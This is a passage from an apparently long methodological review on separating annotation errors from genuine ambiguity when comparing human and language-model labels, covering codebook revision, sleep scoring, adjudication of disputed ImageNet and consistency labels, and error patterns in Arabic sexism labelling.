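- **Answering questions.** A model wrote six questions about each of twelve labels, for example on how to tell it from a similar label. The experts answered without seeing the utterances, and a model revised the codebook from their answers.
- **Explaining labels.** The experts labelled 120 disputed utterances and gave a reason for each label, without seeing what the models had chosen. A model revised the codebook from these labels and reasons.

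The same six models then labelled the test set with each version of the codebook.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Models' combined label matches the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| January version | | 53.4% |
| Model's revision without experts | none | 53.1% |
| Model's revision after checking | 0.9 hours | 52.0% to 53.7% |
| Revision from answers to questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Revision from explained labels | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
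| Experts' own July version | about 300 hours, including labelling | 57.8% |

Revising the codebook from explained labels removed about a quarter of the mismatches. The models and the test set stayed the same, so these mismatches came from information missing from the January codebook. The model's revision without experts helps rule out the possibility that any rewrite by a strong model would have helped. That model had information about which labels the other models confused, but not about which side of a boundary the experts preferred.

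The improvement was also largest where the models had disagreed most. On the ten most disputed labels, the F1 score nearly doubled, while on the ten least disputed it rose only from 0.66 to 0.73.

Surprisingly, three hours of explaining labels beat six months of revising the codebook, though the same experts did both. He and colleagues suggest that a codebook written for people may not be the best one for models. The experts may also have shared rules that they wrote down only when they had to justify individual labels. But the comparison is uneven, because the experts explained the labels after finishing the July codebook and could draw on everything they had learned by then. They also never revisited a label once they had agreed on it, so some test labels may follow rules that had changed by the July version.

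The 64.9% measures how well the models reproduce the decisions of the two experts who gave the explanations. Other tutoring experts might draw the boundaries elsewhere. The two experts had recorded more than one correct label for 6.1% of the test utterances, but the scoring accepted only the first. Some of the mismatches are therefore labels that the experts had also recorded as correct, but these account for at most about six of the 35 percentage points of mismatch.

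### Giving sleep scorers measurements

A rule can be clear and still hard to apply by eye. Technologists scoring sleep have to judge whether slow delta waves take up more than 6 seconds of a 30-second epoch, and they can agree on that threshold but disagree about whether an epoch meets it. Younes and Hanly (2016), in *Minimizing Interrater Variability in Staging Sleep by Use of Computer-Derived Features*, attribute most disagreement between scorers to this judgement and two others: whether a waking pattern lasts more than 15 seconds, and whether the epoch contains spindles or K complexes, brief wave patterns that help to identify N2 sleep.

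They took two technologists' scorings of 56 recordings and had each scoring modified separately, using computer measurements of sleep depth and delta waves and computer detection of spindles and K complexes. Agreement between the two scorings rose from 78.9% to 96.5%, so about five sixths of the disagreement disappeared without any change to the rules. This suggests that the scorers disagreed more because the recordings were hard to score than because the rules were ambiguous. Many epochs that Younes and colleagues classed as equivocal may have one correct stage under the manual, which scorers could find by measuring the waves instead of estimating.

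However, two scorings adjusted to the same measurements will converge even if the measurements are wrong. Younes and Hanly counted a change as an error if it produced a stage that no technologist had chosen in any of seven scorings of the recording. By this count, errors affected 7.1% of epochs in one modified scoring and 6.9% in the other. The two scorings differed on only 3.5% of epochs, so on at least 3.6% they must have shared a stage that no technologist had chosen. Part of the new agreement therefore comes from epochs where both scorings departed from human judgement in the same way, and these departures could be corrections or computer errors.

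Agreement rose much less when technologists could overrule the computer. In *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times* (Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman, 2022), twelve technologists from one Dutch centre manually scored five recordings for each of four tasks. At least four months later, they corrected a computer's scoring of the same recordings, without knowing they had seen them before.

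| Task | Kappa by hand | Kappa when correcting the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep stages | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Leg movements | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Breathing events | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Arousals | 0.58 | 0.65 |

When technologists started from the computer's sleep stages, the gap to perfect agreement shrank by only about a sixth. Even this may exaggerate how much the computer clarified the staging, because people who start from the same scoring and leave most of it alone will agree more whether or not it is right. The result does not contradict Younes and Hanly, because these technologists received finished stages, not the measurements behind them. A better test than either study would show technologists the measurements and let them choose the stage.

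### Rating replies or choosing between them

Changing the form of the question can also change which items look ambiguous. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 33 graduate students 720 conversations, each with two possible replies from a language model. In one format the students rated each reply from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better reply and said how much better it was. The same two students judged each conversation in both formats. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

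Agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices, but the students disagreed about different conversations. Their disagreement in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with their disagreement in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous when its two annotators were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, where 1 means the same items. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are "universally ambiguous" and that disagreement depends largely on the task format and the choice of annotators.

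With only two annotators per item, a low overlap is weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose 40% of the conversations are equally ambiguous in both formats, and in each format the two annotators are at least three points apart on a random quarter of these. Each format would then flag 10% of the conversations, but only a quarter of those flagged in one format would be flagged in the other. The overlap would be 0.25 even though the format has no effect. The actual shares flagged were similar, at 10% for ratings and 13% for choices.

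In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the reply each student rated higher matched the student's own direct choice 60% of the time. Two different students using the same format matched 54% to 59% of the time, so people were hardly more consistent with themselves across formats than with somebody else within one. The two formats may draw attention to different qualities, or many students may have been undecided and would have changed their answers anyway. Retesting the same students in the same format would help distinguish these explanations, but that comparison is missing. Either way, it would be unwise to take a list of ambiguous items from one format and use it in another.

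The evidence about the choice of annotators comes partly from eight small language models of at most 8 billion parameters. The models mostly disagreed about different items than the students did (the correlation was about 0.1). This seems to conflict with the political science replication, where people and models disagreed about the same texts. But in the main comparison, the small models did not follow any instructions. Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred each model's preference from the probability it assigned to the two replies. When they asked four models directly, the answers correlated with the human labels at 0.25 at most. Because these models barely reproduce human judgements, their results are weak evidence about whether capable models find the same items hard as people do.

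### Dividing a model's errors between the task and the model

The replication, the tutoring study and the sleep studies mostly changed what the labellers were given. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, kept the codebook fixed and changed the model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. They also propose a formula for how much of a model's error comes from the task. Their four tasks, all from education, use ordered scales:

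- six levels of learning objective
- four levels of teaching move in a tutoring dialogue
- three degrees to which a teacher builds on a student's remark
- four grades of grammatical correctness

For each task they took 150 items whose labels earlier annotators had settled, and treated those labels as correct.

To estimate how error-prone the task itself is, Xu and colleagues recruited two education graduate students who had not helped create the reference labels. The students followed the same instructions as the models and labelled 40 items per task in two sets of 20, with breaks and no time limit. Xu and colleagues reason that if relevant expertise and unhurried work remove most slips, the remaining human errors should mainly reflect the task.

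They call an error a boundary error if the label is one level away from the reference, and a conceptual error if it is two or more levels away. Rating a sentence 3 for grammar when the reference is 4 is a boundary error, and rating it 1 is a conceptual error. The two kinds can have different costs for the people who use the labels, so Xu and colleagues calculate each separately:

task-driven part = h × m / (h + m)

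model-specific part = m − h × m / (h + m) = m² / (h + m)

Here h is the share of the students' labels with that kind of error, and m is the share of the model's.

GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, and almost all of the improvement came from the model-specific part. The task-driven part changed by less than one percentage point. It also stayed largely the same across five ways of prompting and an automatic method that improved the prompt using up to 300 labelled examples. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models and prompts have little effect on errors rooted in the task, and that the task-driven part shows how far prompting can raise accuracy.

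The formula produces some of this stability by itself. The table shows what happens when the students err on 10% of items and the model improves.

| Model's error rate, m | Task-driven part | Model-specific part |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.0% | 32.0% |
| 30% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| 20% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 1.7% |

When the model's error rate falls from 40% to 30%, the task-driven part drops by only half a percentage point, whatever caused the errors. It stays close to the students' error rate as long as the model errs far more often than the students, but the calculation only partly guarantees this stability. If the students' error rate were 30%, the same improvement would lower the task-driven part from 17.1% to 15.0%, so a change of less than one point would be more informative.

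The lower rows show two further problems. When a model errs exactly as often as careful people, half of its errors are still attributed to the model. The part attributed to the task also shrinks as the model improves, so it cannot be a fixed limit. Someone who tested only the weakest model would estimate the unavoidable error at 8%, but a later model could err on only 5% of items.

Overall error rates also don't show whether people and the model err on the same items. Suppose each mislabels 10 of 100 items. If they mislabel the same 10 items and choose the same wrong levels, the task or the reference label is probably at fault. If the two sets of errors don't overlap, people correctly labelled every item the model got wrong. The formula gives 5% and 5% in both cases. Xu and colleagues had human and model labels for the same items, so they could have compared them one by one. Even then, shared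 errors could come from difficulty as well as ambiguity.

The human error rates are also rough. The main results use 20 items per task, or 40 labels from the two students, so an error rate of 10% means four wrong labels. The long-run rate could then plausibly be between about 3% and 24%. For a model with a 40% error rate, that puts the task-driven part between about 3% and 15%. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns with 30 and 40 items, which makes a fluke less likely, but the margins are still wide.

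The distinction between boundary and conceptual errors seems to match what annotators experience. After the test, both student annotators ranked the tasks by how blurred the boundaries felt and by how hard it was to tell distant levels apart, and their rankings matched the errors they had made. Optimising the prompt with 200 more labelled examples considerably improved results on the task about building on a student's remark, where most errors were boundary errors, but helped little on the teaching-move task, where most were conceptual. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend adding examples when boundary errors dominate and rewriting definitions when conceptual errors do.

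That advice is plausible, but it rests on four tasks, and the number of levels affects the mix of errors. Random guessing on items spread evenly across the levels would give these results:

| Levels on the scale | Correct | Boundary errors | Conceptual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| 6 | 17% | 28% | 56% |

On a three-level scale, a wrong label for a middle item can never count as a conceptual error, because both other levels are adjacent to it. The task about building on a student's remark has three levels, so some of its extra boundary errors would appear even if the labeller's choices were unrelated to the content.

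Comparing the two models directly is sounder than using the formula. Mismatches that disappeared with GPT-5 were probably errors by GPT-3.5, unless GPT-5 was trained on the reference labels, which is possible because all four datasets are public. The remaining mismatches could come from the task, the reference labels or GPT-5, and a stronger model might remove more of them.

### When a stricter codebook measures something else

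A codebook can produce near-perfect agreement by replacing the concept with something easier to check. If the question "Is there a dog in this image?" became "Does the image show an animal with four legs?", annotators would agree about the wolf, the malamute and the terrier, but they would also answer yes to a cat. Nakamura and colleagues make the same point about keyword counts, which anybody can repeat exactly but which usually miss much of what the researcher wants to measure. They also warn against telling annotators to answer no whenever a text is unclear. This rule may raise agreement, but only by keeping the annotators' doubts out of the labels.

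Their revised codebook for climate security shows how a useful rule can narrow a concept. The original didn't make clear how to label speeches like the Maldives delegate's. Under the new rule, language about a threat to a country's existence counts only if it also conveys urgency or a need for emergency action. A speech calmly explaining that the country will be under water by the end of the century would not count. The rule suits a study of when states present climate change as an emergency, but a study of which states fear for their survival would miss some of the most relevant speeches.

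One way to detect such a shift is to compare the new labels with those of people who never used the new codebook. After the revision, the three researchers labeling the Cold War documents still disagreed with the original annotators no more than with each other, so there is no sign that they had settled on a reading of their own. The crowd workers' results are less reassuring, because those with the revised codebook agreed with each other much more, but their agreement with the researchers rose only from 60% to 66% (95% confidence interval for the change −6 to +17 percentage points).

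## Having reviewers judge the disputed items again

Changing the codebook or the model can show why a group of mismatches arose, but it rarely settles which label is right for one photograph. That takes adjudication, in which reviewers look at disputed items again and decide which labels are defensible. Traditionally, reviewers must agree on one label per item, so they would have to choose a single label for the wolf, just as the Dawid and Skene model assumes a single true label. To separate errors from ambiguity, reviewers need more outcomes to choose from.

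### From independent votes to an outcome

The published reviews differ in their details, but their better features combine into one procedure:

1. Collect the mismatches and shuffle in a random sample of items on which the machine and the majority agree.
2. Choose reviewers who know the subject well enough to recognise a malamute, and who preferably have no stake in the result.
3. Show them the item, the codebook and the candidate labels in random order. Hide the vote split, the machine's confidence and the source of each label.
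4. Have each reviewer decide alone, for every candidate label, whether it is defensible, and write down a reason.
5. Let the reviewers discuss the items on which they differ and vote again, keeping a record of both votes.
6. Read the outcome from the final verdicts on the two labels.

| Machine's label | Majority label | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not defensible | Defensible | Machine error | The terrier, where only the labeller answers no |
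| Defensible | Not defensible | Human error | The malamute, which three of five annotators take for a wolf |
| Defensible | Defensible | Both defensible | The wolf, when the codebook doesn't mention wolves |
| Not defensible | Not defensible | Both wrong | A coyote that the machine labels "fox" and the majority "dog" |
| Reviewers cannot tell | Reviewers cannot tell | Cannot be decided | The grainy night-time picture |

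The written reasons matter most when a reviewer can't decide. "The picture is too dark" means no reviewer could decide, but "I don't know these breeds" only means the item needs a different reviewer.

Some tasks need more detailed verdicts. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), language models marked passages of text that contained problems such as contradictions or propaganda. Reviewers who did not know the source of each annotation sorted a sample into correct, partially correct, wrong category, incorrect and undecidable. The "wrong category" option was useful because the models often found a real problem but misnamed it, for example by calling a contradictory statement incoherent. With only "correct" and "incorrect", the reviewers could not have distinguished these cases from false alarms.

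### Annotators who review their own labels

The original annotators can also act as reviewers if enough time passes. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to create VariErr, the dataset on which Chew and colleagues later tested their model of labelling error. The four annotators were master's students and the study's first author. They could give each of the 500 sentence pairs more than one label ("follows", "contradicts" or "neither"), and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they gave. Chew and colleagues point out that explanations written at the time of labelling record the annotators' reasoning better than later justifications would.

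The first round produced 1,933 pairs of a label and an explanation. At least a month later, the same four annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written it. That gave 7,732 judgements. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours.

A label counts as an error if none of the people who chose it approved their own explanation in the second round. In one example, the first sentence says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents per piece for preprints, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5.

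| Label | Explanation, in short | Verdict of its own writer | Verdict of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | The price is 5 dollars | Rejected | All reject |
| Neither (two writers) | The text gives no maximum price | Both approve | All approve |
| Contradicts | The text gives cents, not dollars | Rejected | Two approve, one rejects |

The labels "follows" and "contradicts" are both errors under this definition. If Weber-Genzel and colleagues had used the majority judgment of the other annotators instead, "contradicts" would have been a valid label.

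The annotators had assigned 878 labels, counting each label once per item, and 129 of them (14.7%) were errors. The other annotators were stricter and would have rejected 236 (27%). With the 129 errors removed, items still had an average of 1.5 labels, down from 1.76. Error and ambiguity were therefore both common in this dataset, though the error rate would probably be lower elsewhere, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues drew the items from a collection on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

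The definition catches slips and misreadings well, because people readily recognise them on a second look. It also improves on a plain retest, since someone who took the malamute for a wolf would now read a colleague's note about the animal's markings. But annotators who are still not persuaded can preserve a wrong label by approving it. Of 153 rejected explanations for "neither", 92 were rejected only by other annotators, while their writers stood by them. An annotator who sees three colleagues give the same reason may also abandon a defensible minority reading, as the annotator who chose "contradicts" perhaps did.

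### Can a program find the same errors?

Two rounds of labelling are expensive, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether cheaper methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspect. Average precision measures how near the top the errors are. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about 14.7, the percentage of labels that are errors.

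| Ranking based on | Average precision | Errors among the 100 most suspect labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 14.7 | 15 |
| How readily a small language model learned each label in training | 22.8 | 24 |
| GPT-4's rating of the explanations | 31.3 | 46 |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 32.5 | 35 |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8 | 42 |
| Approval by the other three annotators | 46.5 | 47 |

Even the best of these rankings put more valid labels than errors in its top 100. For GPT-4 and the human votes, nearly all the false alarms were valid labels on items with more than one valid label. These methods identified unpopular labels but could not separate mistakes from minority readings. Ranking labels by the four annotators' votes and breaking ties with the small model's training record did slightly better, with an average precision of 50.4.

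In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried to automate both rounds. Four open language models wrote explanations for every possible label and then rated them. The best average precision was 26.8, lower than GPT-4's, but GPT-4's task was easier because it was given the annotators' own explanations. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

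Zuo and colleagues also report a result that complicates the definition of an error. They trained two small models to predict how 100 crowd workers had divided their votes on other items. The predictions became worse when the training data left out the labels that the annotators had withdrawn, with the average divergence from the crowd's votes rising from about 0.17 to 0.25. Some withdrawn labels may have been reasonable after all, or crowd workers may make the same mistakes. The method may also be partly responsible, because it gave equal weight to each label that remained and none to the rest. When only one label remains, the model is trained to predict a unanimous vote, which is rare among 100 people.

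### Two reviews of ImageNet

The best-known adjudications concern ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers long used to measure progress in image recognition. Each photograph had one label, and the original annotators had considered one candidate label at a time. An annotator who is asked only whether a photograph shows a passenger car may well say yes to a school bus, without knowing that "school bus" is also a category.

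In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) showed raters up to eight candidate labels for a photograph together. Five raters judged each candidate. The researchers used the Dawid and Skene method to combine the answers for each candidate separately, so a photograph could keep several labels.

In a follow-up, raters looked at predictions scored as mistakes, along with the supposedly correct labels and example photographs. They sorted the predictions into clear mistakes, acceptable predictions, and undecidable cases. Better models made fewer clear mistakes, but raters accepted a sizeable share of every model's supposed mistakes. They accepted a much larger share of the predictions that had failed against the original labels than of those that had failed against the new ones. Many of the undecidable cases involved closely related categories that only specialists can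 tell apart. These photographs are difficult rather than ambiguous, and Beyer and colleagues suggest that experts may be needed to label them.

Two years later, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) did use a more careful panel in *When does dough become a bagel?* They started from 20,000 photographs for which an earlier panel had listed every label it considered correct. Their image classifier still made 676 apparent mistakes. The title comes from one of them, in which the label was "dough" and the model answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel.

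The five reviewers were the researchers themselves. Each voted alone on whether 221 of the predictions, which the earlier panel had never seen, were correct, wrong or unclear. If they disagreed, those in the minority could make their case before a final vote, and a tie counted as unclear. Sometimes one reviewer had found evidence that the others had missed. In one photograph, the model had labelled a yellow car a taxi although nothing else marked it as one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, and an image search then showed taxis of the same car model with the same style of number plate, so an item that had looked ambiguous was only difficult.

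The panel accepted the model's answer, or found fault with the original label, on 140 of these 221 photographs. It then reviewed the remaining 536 apparent mistakes, including those the earlier panel had rejected, and overturned or set aside another 158. In total, 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes were correct answers, unclear cases or the result of faulty labels. The reviewers divided the other 378 into four categories.

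| Kind of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar categories | 64.0% | A wall clock labelled "sundial" |
| Naming a similar category when the object has none of its own | 14.3% | A chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| Relying on the surroundings or another misleading cue | 13.8% | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer |
| Failing on an untypical example | 7.9% | An unusual stove labelled "hamper" |

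The reviewers also rated the severity of each mistake. A major mistake is one that a person who knows the categories would find obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. A minor mistake is subtler, such as confusing two breeds of large white dog. About 41% of the 378 mistakes were major. The rating measures how obvious a mistake is, which is at best a rough guide to how much harm it does.

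The panel described some minor mistakes as so subtle that trained experts might debate them, so those cases arguably belong under "both defensible". Only the major mistakes, fewer than a quarter of the original 676, are machine errors beyond reasonable dispute.

The panel's category boundaries are also open to doubt because the reviewers based them partly on existing labels of uncertain quality. When a category was vague, they followed ImageNet's labels for other photographs, even where these conflicted with the definition. This kept their decisions consistent with the dataset.

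The main result held for a second model. Of its 198 new predictions that were counted as mistakes, the panel judged 82 correct and found another 10 problematic, again almost half. Both models are several years old, so the figures are mainly useful as a warning against assuming that every mismatch is a model error.

### Language models that flag human labels

Reviewers can save time by starting with the human labels that a capable model rates as most doubtful. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (*Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, 2025) tested this on four datasets in which people had judged whether a text is factually consistent with a source passage. The language models GPT-4 and PaLM 2 labelled 160 items from each dataset with four prompts, and the researchers averaged the results. Two of the researchers then reviewed every item on which the models and the original label differed.

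| Type of text | Models disagree with the original label | Original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Factual claims | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong. Across the four datasets, the reviewers sided with the models on about 46% of the mismatches and with the original label on the rest. When the models' confidence was above 95%, over two thirds of the mismatched labels were human errors. Confident disagreement is therefore a good reason to review an item again, but replacing those labels automatically could still introduce a new error up to a third of the time.

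Here too, discussion raised the two reviewers' agreement on the disputed items, from 76% to 93%. In 69% of the changed answers, a reviewer moved from "consistent" to "inconsistent", typically because the other had spotted a flaw in the text. This suggests difficulty rather than ambiguity, since the reviewer had missed a flaw that was already there. Discussion can also make people give in to a more confident colleague, so the 93% does not measure agreement between independent judges. The final labels also did not allow for two defensible answers, so the error rates may include some ambiguous items.

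### Hiding where a label came from

The reviewers in the 2022 ImageNet study saw which label was the model's and how confident the model was. A doubtful reviewer could be persuaded to accept a prediction by seeing a score of 99%, and another could be stricter because the label came from a machine. Nobody measured either effect, so the count of 298 overturned mistakes might be too high or too low. Nahum and colleagues avoided the problem by showing their reviewers neither the original label nor the models' answer. Their reviewers accepted the models' answer about as often as the ImageNet panel did, but the tasks are too different for the similarity to rule out bias in the panel.

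Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, showed how to hide the source of each label when reviewers compare two. An algorithm flagged ImageNet photographs whose label looked wrong given an image classifier's predictions. The three researchers and an experienced labeller then reviewed 934 flagged photographs mixed with 1,000 unflagged ones. For each, they chose the dataset's label, the classifier's most likely alternative, both, or neither. They did not know which photographs the algorithm had flagged, and the two labels appeared in random order.

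An attentive reviewer could have worked out which option was the dataset's label, because the reviewers went through the categories in order and usually saw one flagged and one unflagged photograph from each, both with the same dataset label. Shuffling the categories would have prevented this, but Northcutt and colleagues kept them in order because it made reviewing faster and helped the reviewers learn to tell related categories apart.

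Reviewers need expertise even when they don't know where each label came from. Crowd workers who saw the same kind of comparison sometimes chose the classifier's label when the experts found that neither fitted. For a photograph labelled "tick", the workers accepted the classifier's suggestion of "scorpion", but the animal was a camel spider. The workers spent about 5 seconds on each photograph, compared with 67 for the experts.

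### The mistakes that a review of mismatches misses

If the automated labeller had also mistaken the malamute for a wolf, it would have matched the majority label, and nobody would have looked at the photograph again. Reviewers who see only the mismatches can overturn errors already counted against the machine but can't find new ones, so its score can only rise or stay the same.

Suppose an automated labeller matches the human majority label on 800 of 1,000 items. Reviewers examine the 200 mismatches and find 100 machine errors, 60 human errors and 40 items on which both labels are defensible. Suppose also that the machine and the majority are both wrong on 40 of the 800 matching items, which nobody reviewed.

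| | Machine's accuracy | Majority label's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label treated as correct | 80% | 100% |
| After reviewing the mismatches | 90% | 94% |
| After also finding the 40 shared errors | 86% | 90% |

Reviewing only the mismatches inflates the accuracy of both the machine and the majority label by four percentage points, because both gave the same wrong answer on those 40 items. The gap between them is therefore correct even without the extra review. A researcher needs to review the agreements to measure how often the machine is right, but not to find out whether it beats the majority label.

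Reviewing a model's apparent mistakes again can make comparisons with other labellers unfair. Vasudevan and colleagues report that their model scored 97.8% on a subset of 1,000 photographs, about four photographs ahead of the best human labeller from an earlier study, who scored 97.4%. Their panel had re-examined all of the model's apparent mistakes, including answers that the earlier panel had rejected. The human labeller's rejected answers were re-examined only if one of the reviewed models had given the same answer.

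The same applies to the model rankings in Nahum and colleagues' study, which kept the original label wherever GPT-4 and PaLM 2 both agreed with it. On the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and it moved from third place to first among nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained for the task, fell from second place to eighth. Some of that fall probably reflects real errors, since DeBERTa had matched labels that turned out to be wrong. But when DeBERTa disagreed with a label that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 both accepted, nobody checked whether DeBERTa was right.

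Neither ImageNet review rechecked a photograph when all its models agreed with the original label. Beyer and colleagues kept the original label on about 25,000 such photographs because they considered it safe to do so. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never reviewed a mislabeled photograph if every model they evaluated repeated the wrong label.

A review of only the disputed items may miss many errors. Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the algorithm had not flagged. The experts disputed the label on 16% of them, which raised the estimated share of faulty labels in ImageNet from 6% to about 20%. In more than half of these disputes, both labels applied, which is not an error if several labels can be defensible. Without those cases, 6.9% of the labels on unflagged photographs were wrong, compared with 28.3% on flagged ones. But the algorithm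 had left 89% of ImageNet unflagged, so roughly two thirds of all the wrong labels were on photographs that a review of flagged items would never have reached. Unflagged photographs are not exactly the same as agreements, since the algorithm flags only the most suspicious mismatches, but in both cases a low error rate in a very large group can add up to more errors than a high rate in a small one.

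The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements and scale up the result:

accuracy = (M + A × s) / N

where M is the number of mismatches on which the machine's label is defensible, A is the number of agreements, s is the share of sampled agreements on which the shared label is defensible, and N is the number of items. In the example, M is 100, A is 800 and N is 1,000. If reviewers check 100 of the agreements and reject five, s is 0.95 and the estimated accuracy is 86%.

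With a sample of 100, the true rate of shared errors could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%, which puts the machine's accuracy between about 81% and 89%. Even the top of that range is below the 90% estimated from the mismatches alone. Mixing the sampled agreements with the mismatches also improves the review, because reviewers can't assume that someone has disputed every item they see.

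## Sorting the differences into patterns

Reviewers can decide whether one disputed label is defensible, but they learn little from it about how the labeller treats other items. If an automated labeller answers "no dog" for a photograph of a greyhound, the mistake might be a fluke. If it also answers "no dog" for thirty other greyhounds but for hardly any dogs of other breeds, it has probably learned incorrectly what dogs look like. A recurring kind of mismatch like this is a difference pattern.

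Passing causes such as tiredness would affect all breeds alike, so they can't explain a cluster of thirty-one greyhounds. A pattern like this is therefore better evidence than a single case that the disagreement is what Xu and colleagues call systematic, meaning it has a lasting cause, such as an ambiguous codebook or an annotator's stable bias. The pattern doesn't show what that cause is, though. The labeller may have seen too few greyhounds in training, or its instructions may have left out a rule that the annotators had.

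### From single mismatches to named groups

A researcher can build a set of patterns in six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of mismatches, with enough in each direction to compare those where only the labeller says yes with those where only the majority does.
2. Describe each item in a few words of your own, without a ready-made list of categories.
3. Put similar descriptions together and name each group.
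4. Define each group, with an example that belongs and a similar one that doesn't.
5. Have a second person sort a share of the items using only the definitions, and revise any definition that the two of you apply differently.
6. Count how the annotators voted on the items in each group.

Having only one person sort the differences is risky because the result can depend on who does it. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three researchers independently sorted 127 apparent errors by models that answer questions about images. The first attributed 17 of them (13%) to a bad or ambiguous annotation, the second 22 (17%) and the third 26 (20%).

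Raw agreement can hide how often two coders disagree about which errors are present. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people checked records of AI agents' work for 17 kinds of error. They agreed on 86.8% of their decisions, but their kappa was only 0.47, because most of their agreement was about errors that were absent. When one marked an error, the other marked the same one only a little more than half the time.

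### Similar scores and opposite errors

*What Majority Labels Hide*, a November 2026 study by Bazaid and Zubiaga, follows most of these steps. Its dataset contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled all the comments in that dialect. Under the study's codebook, a comment is sexist if it demeans or discriminates against women, strengthens stereotypes about them, or defends harming them.

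The three annotators agreed on 66% of the comments, so two annotators of the same dialect agreed about 77% of the time. When annotators labeled 96 comments again in later sessions, they repeated their own label 93% of the time. If those comments were typical, accidental mislabeling explains only a small part of the disagreement.

Bazaid and Zubiaga tested several automated labellers on 1,347 of the comments. They trained AraBERT and MARBERT, two small Arabic language models, on the majority labels of other comments. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, the annotators' definition of sexism and, in the main test, 24 labelled examples. Depending on the model and dialect, these three disagreed with the majority label on 30% to 45% of contested comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. One of the three annotators disagrees with the majority on each contested comment, so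 the models did about as well there as a randomly chosen annotator, or somewhat worse. Ambiguity is a less likely explanation for their errors on unanimous comments.

GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT had similar overall scores, with F1 averaged over the two labels at 0.80 and 0.77, respectively. But GPT-5.6 Terra labeled too many comments sexist. False positives made up 71% to 86% of its errors, compared with 42% to 58% for the two trained models, AraBERT and MARBERT. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged more than half of the comments that only one annotator had found sexist, and about a fifth of those that none had. The trained models missed 20% to 22% of the comments that all three annotators had found sexist, while GPT-5.6 Terra missed 7%.

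Part of the difference looks like a shifted boundary between sexist and non-sexist comments. Two of the Moroccan annotators labelled 53% to 54% of the comments sexist, while the third labelled 35% sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the two stricter annotators on 83% to 85% of the comments and with the more lenient one on 73%. These figures don't show which kinds of comment the model flagged.

### Patterns and vote splits together

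One person coded 245 errors, starting from an existing taxonomy of sexism and adding categories for other recurring patterns. Among the comments that only GPT-5.6 Terra flagged, the largest group is religious or modesty prescriptions, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation for Muslim women. Another group is derogatory generalisations about women that most annotators had labelled not sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged all of these, and AraBERT and MARBERT also flagged 11 of them.

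| Group of errors | Comments | Unanimous | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious or modesty prescriptions that only GPT-5.6 Terra flagged | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Derogatory generalisations, labelled not sexist by majority | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| All sexist comments that only AraBERT and MARBERT missed | 73 | 35 | 38 |

In the whole dataset, 28% of the comments labelled not sexist had one dissenting vote. For the religious prescriptions the share was 34%, so the annotators were only slightly more divided about them. Disagreement among these annotators therefore explains few of the flags.

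On 14 of the 19 derogatory generalisations (74%), the models that flagged the comment gave the same answer as a native speaker whom two colleagues had outvoted. That answer also looks defensible under the codebook, since a derogatory generalisation about women would normally demean them. The majority may even have been wrong about some of the 19 comments, including the five on which no annotator dissented. It would be worthwhile for reviewers to look at these comments again.

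Vote splits can also help test whether models score lower on one group of comments because more of them are contested. GPT-5.6 Terra and the four smaller models built for Arabic scored 0.07 to 0.17 lower on Egyptian comments than on those in the other dialects. Bazaid and Zubiaga calculated that the gap would be at most 0.027 if each model had the same error rate in every dialect at a given vote split, so the mix of clear and contested comments explains little of the actual gap. The models may be worse at Egyptian Arabic, but each dialect had its own three annotators, so the Egyptian annotators may instead have applied a different standard.

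### Bias or another reading of the norm

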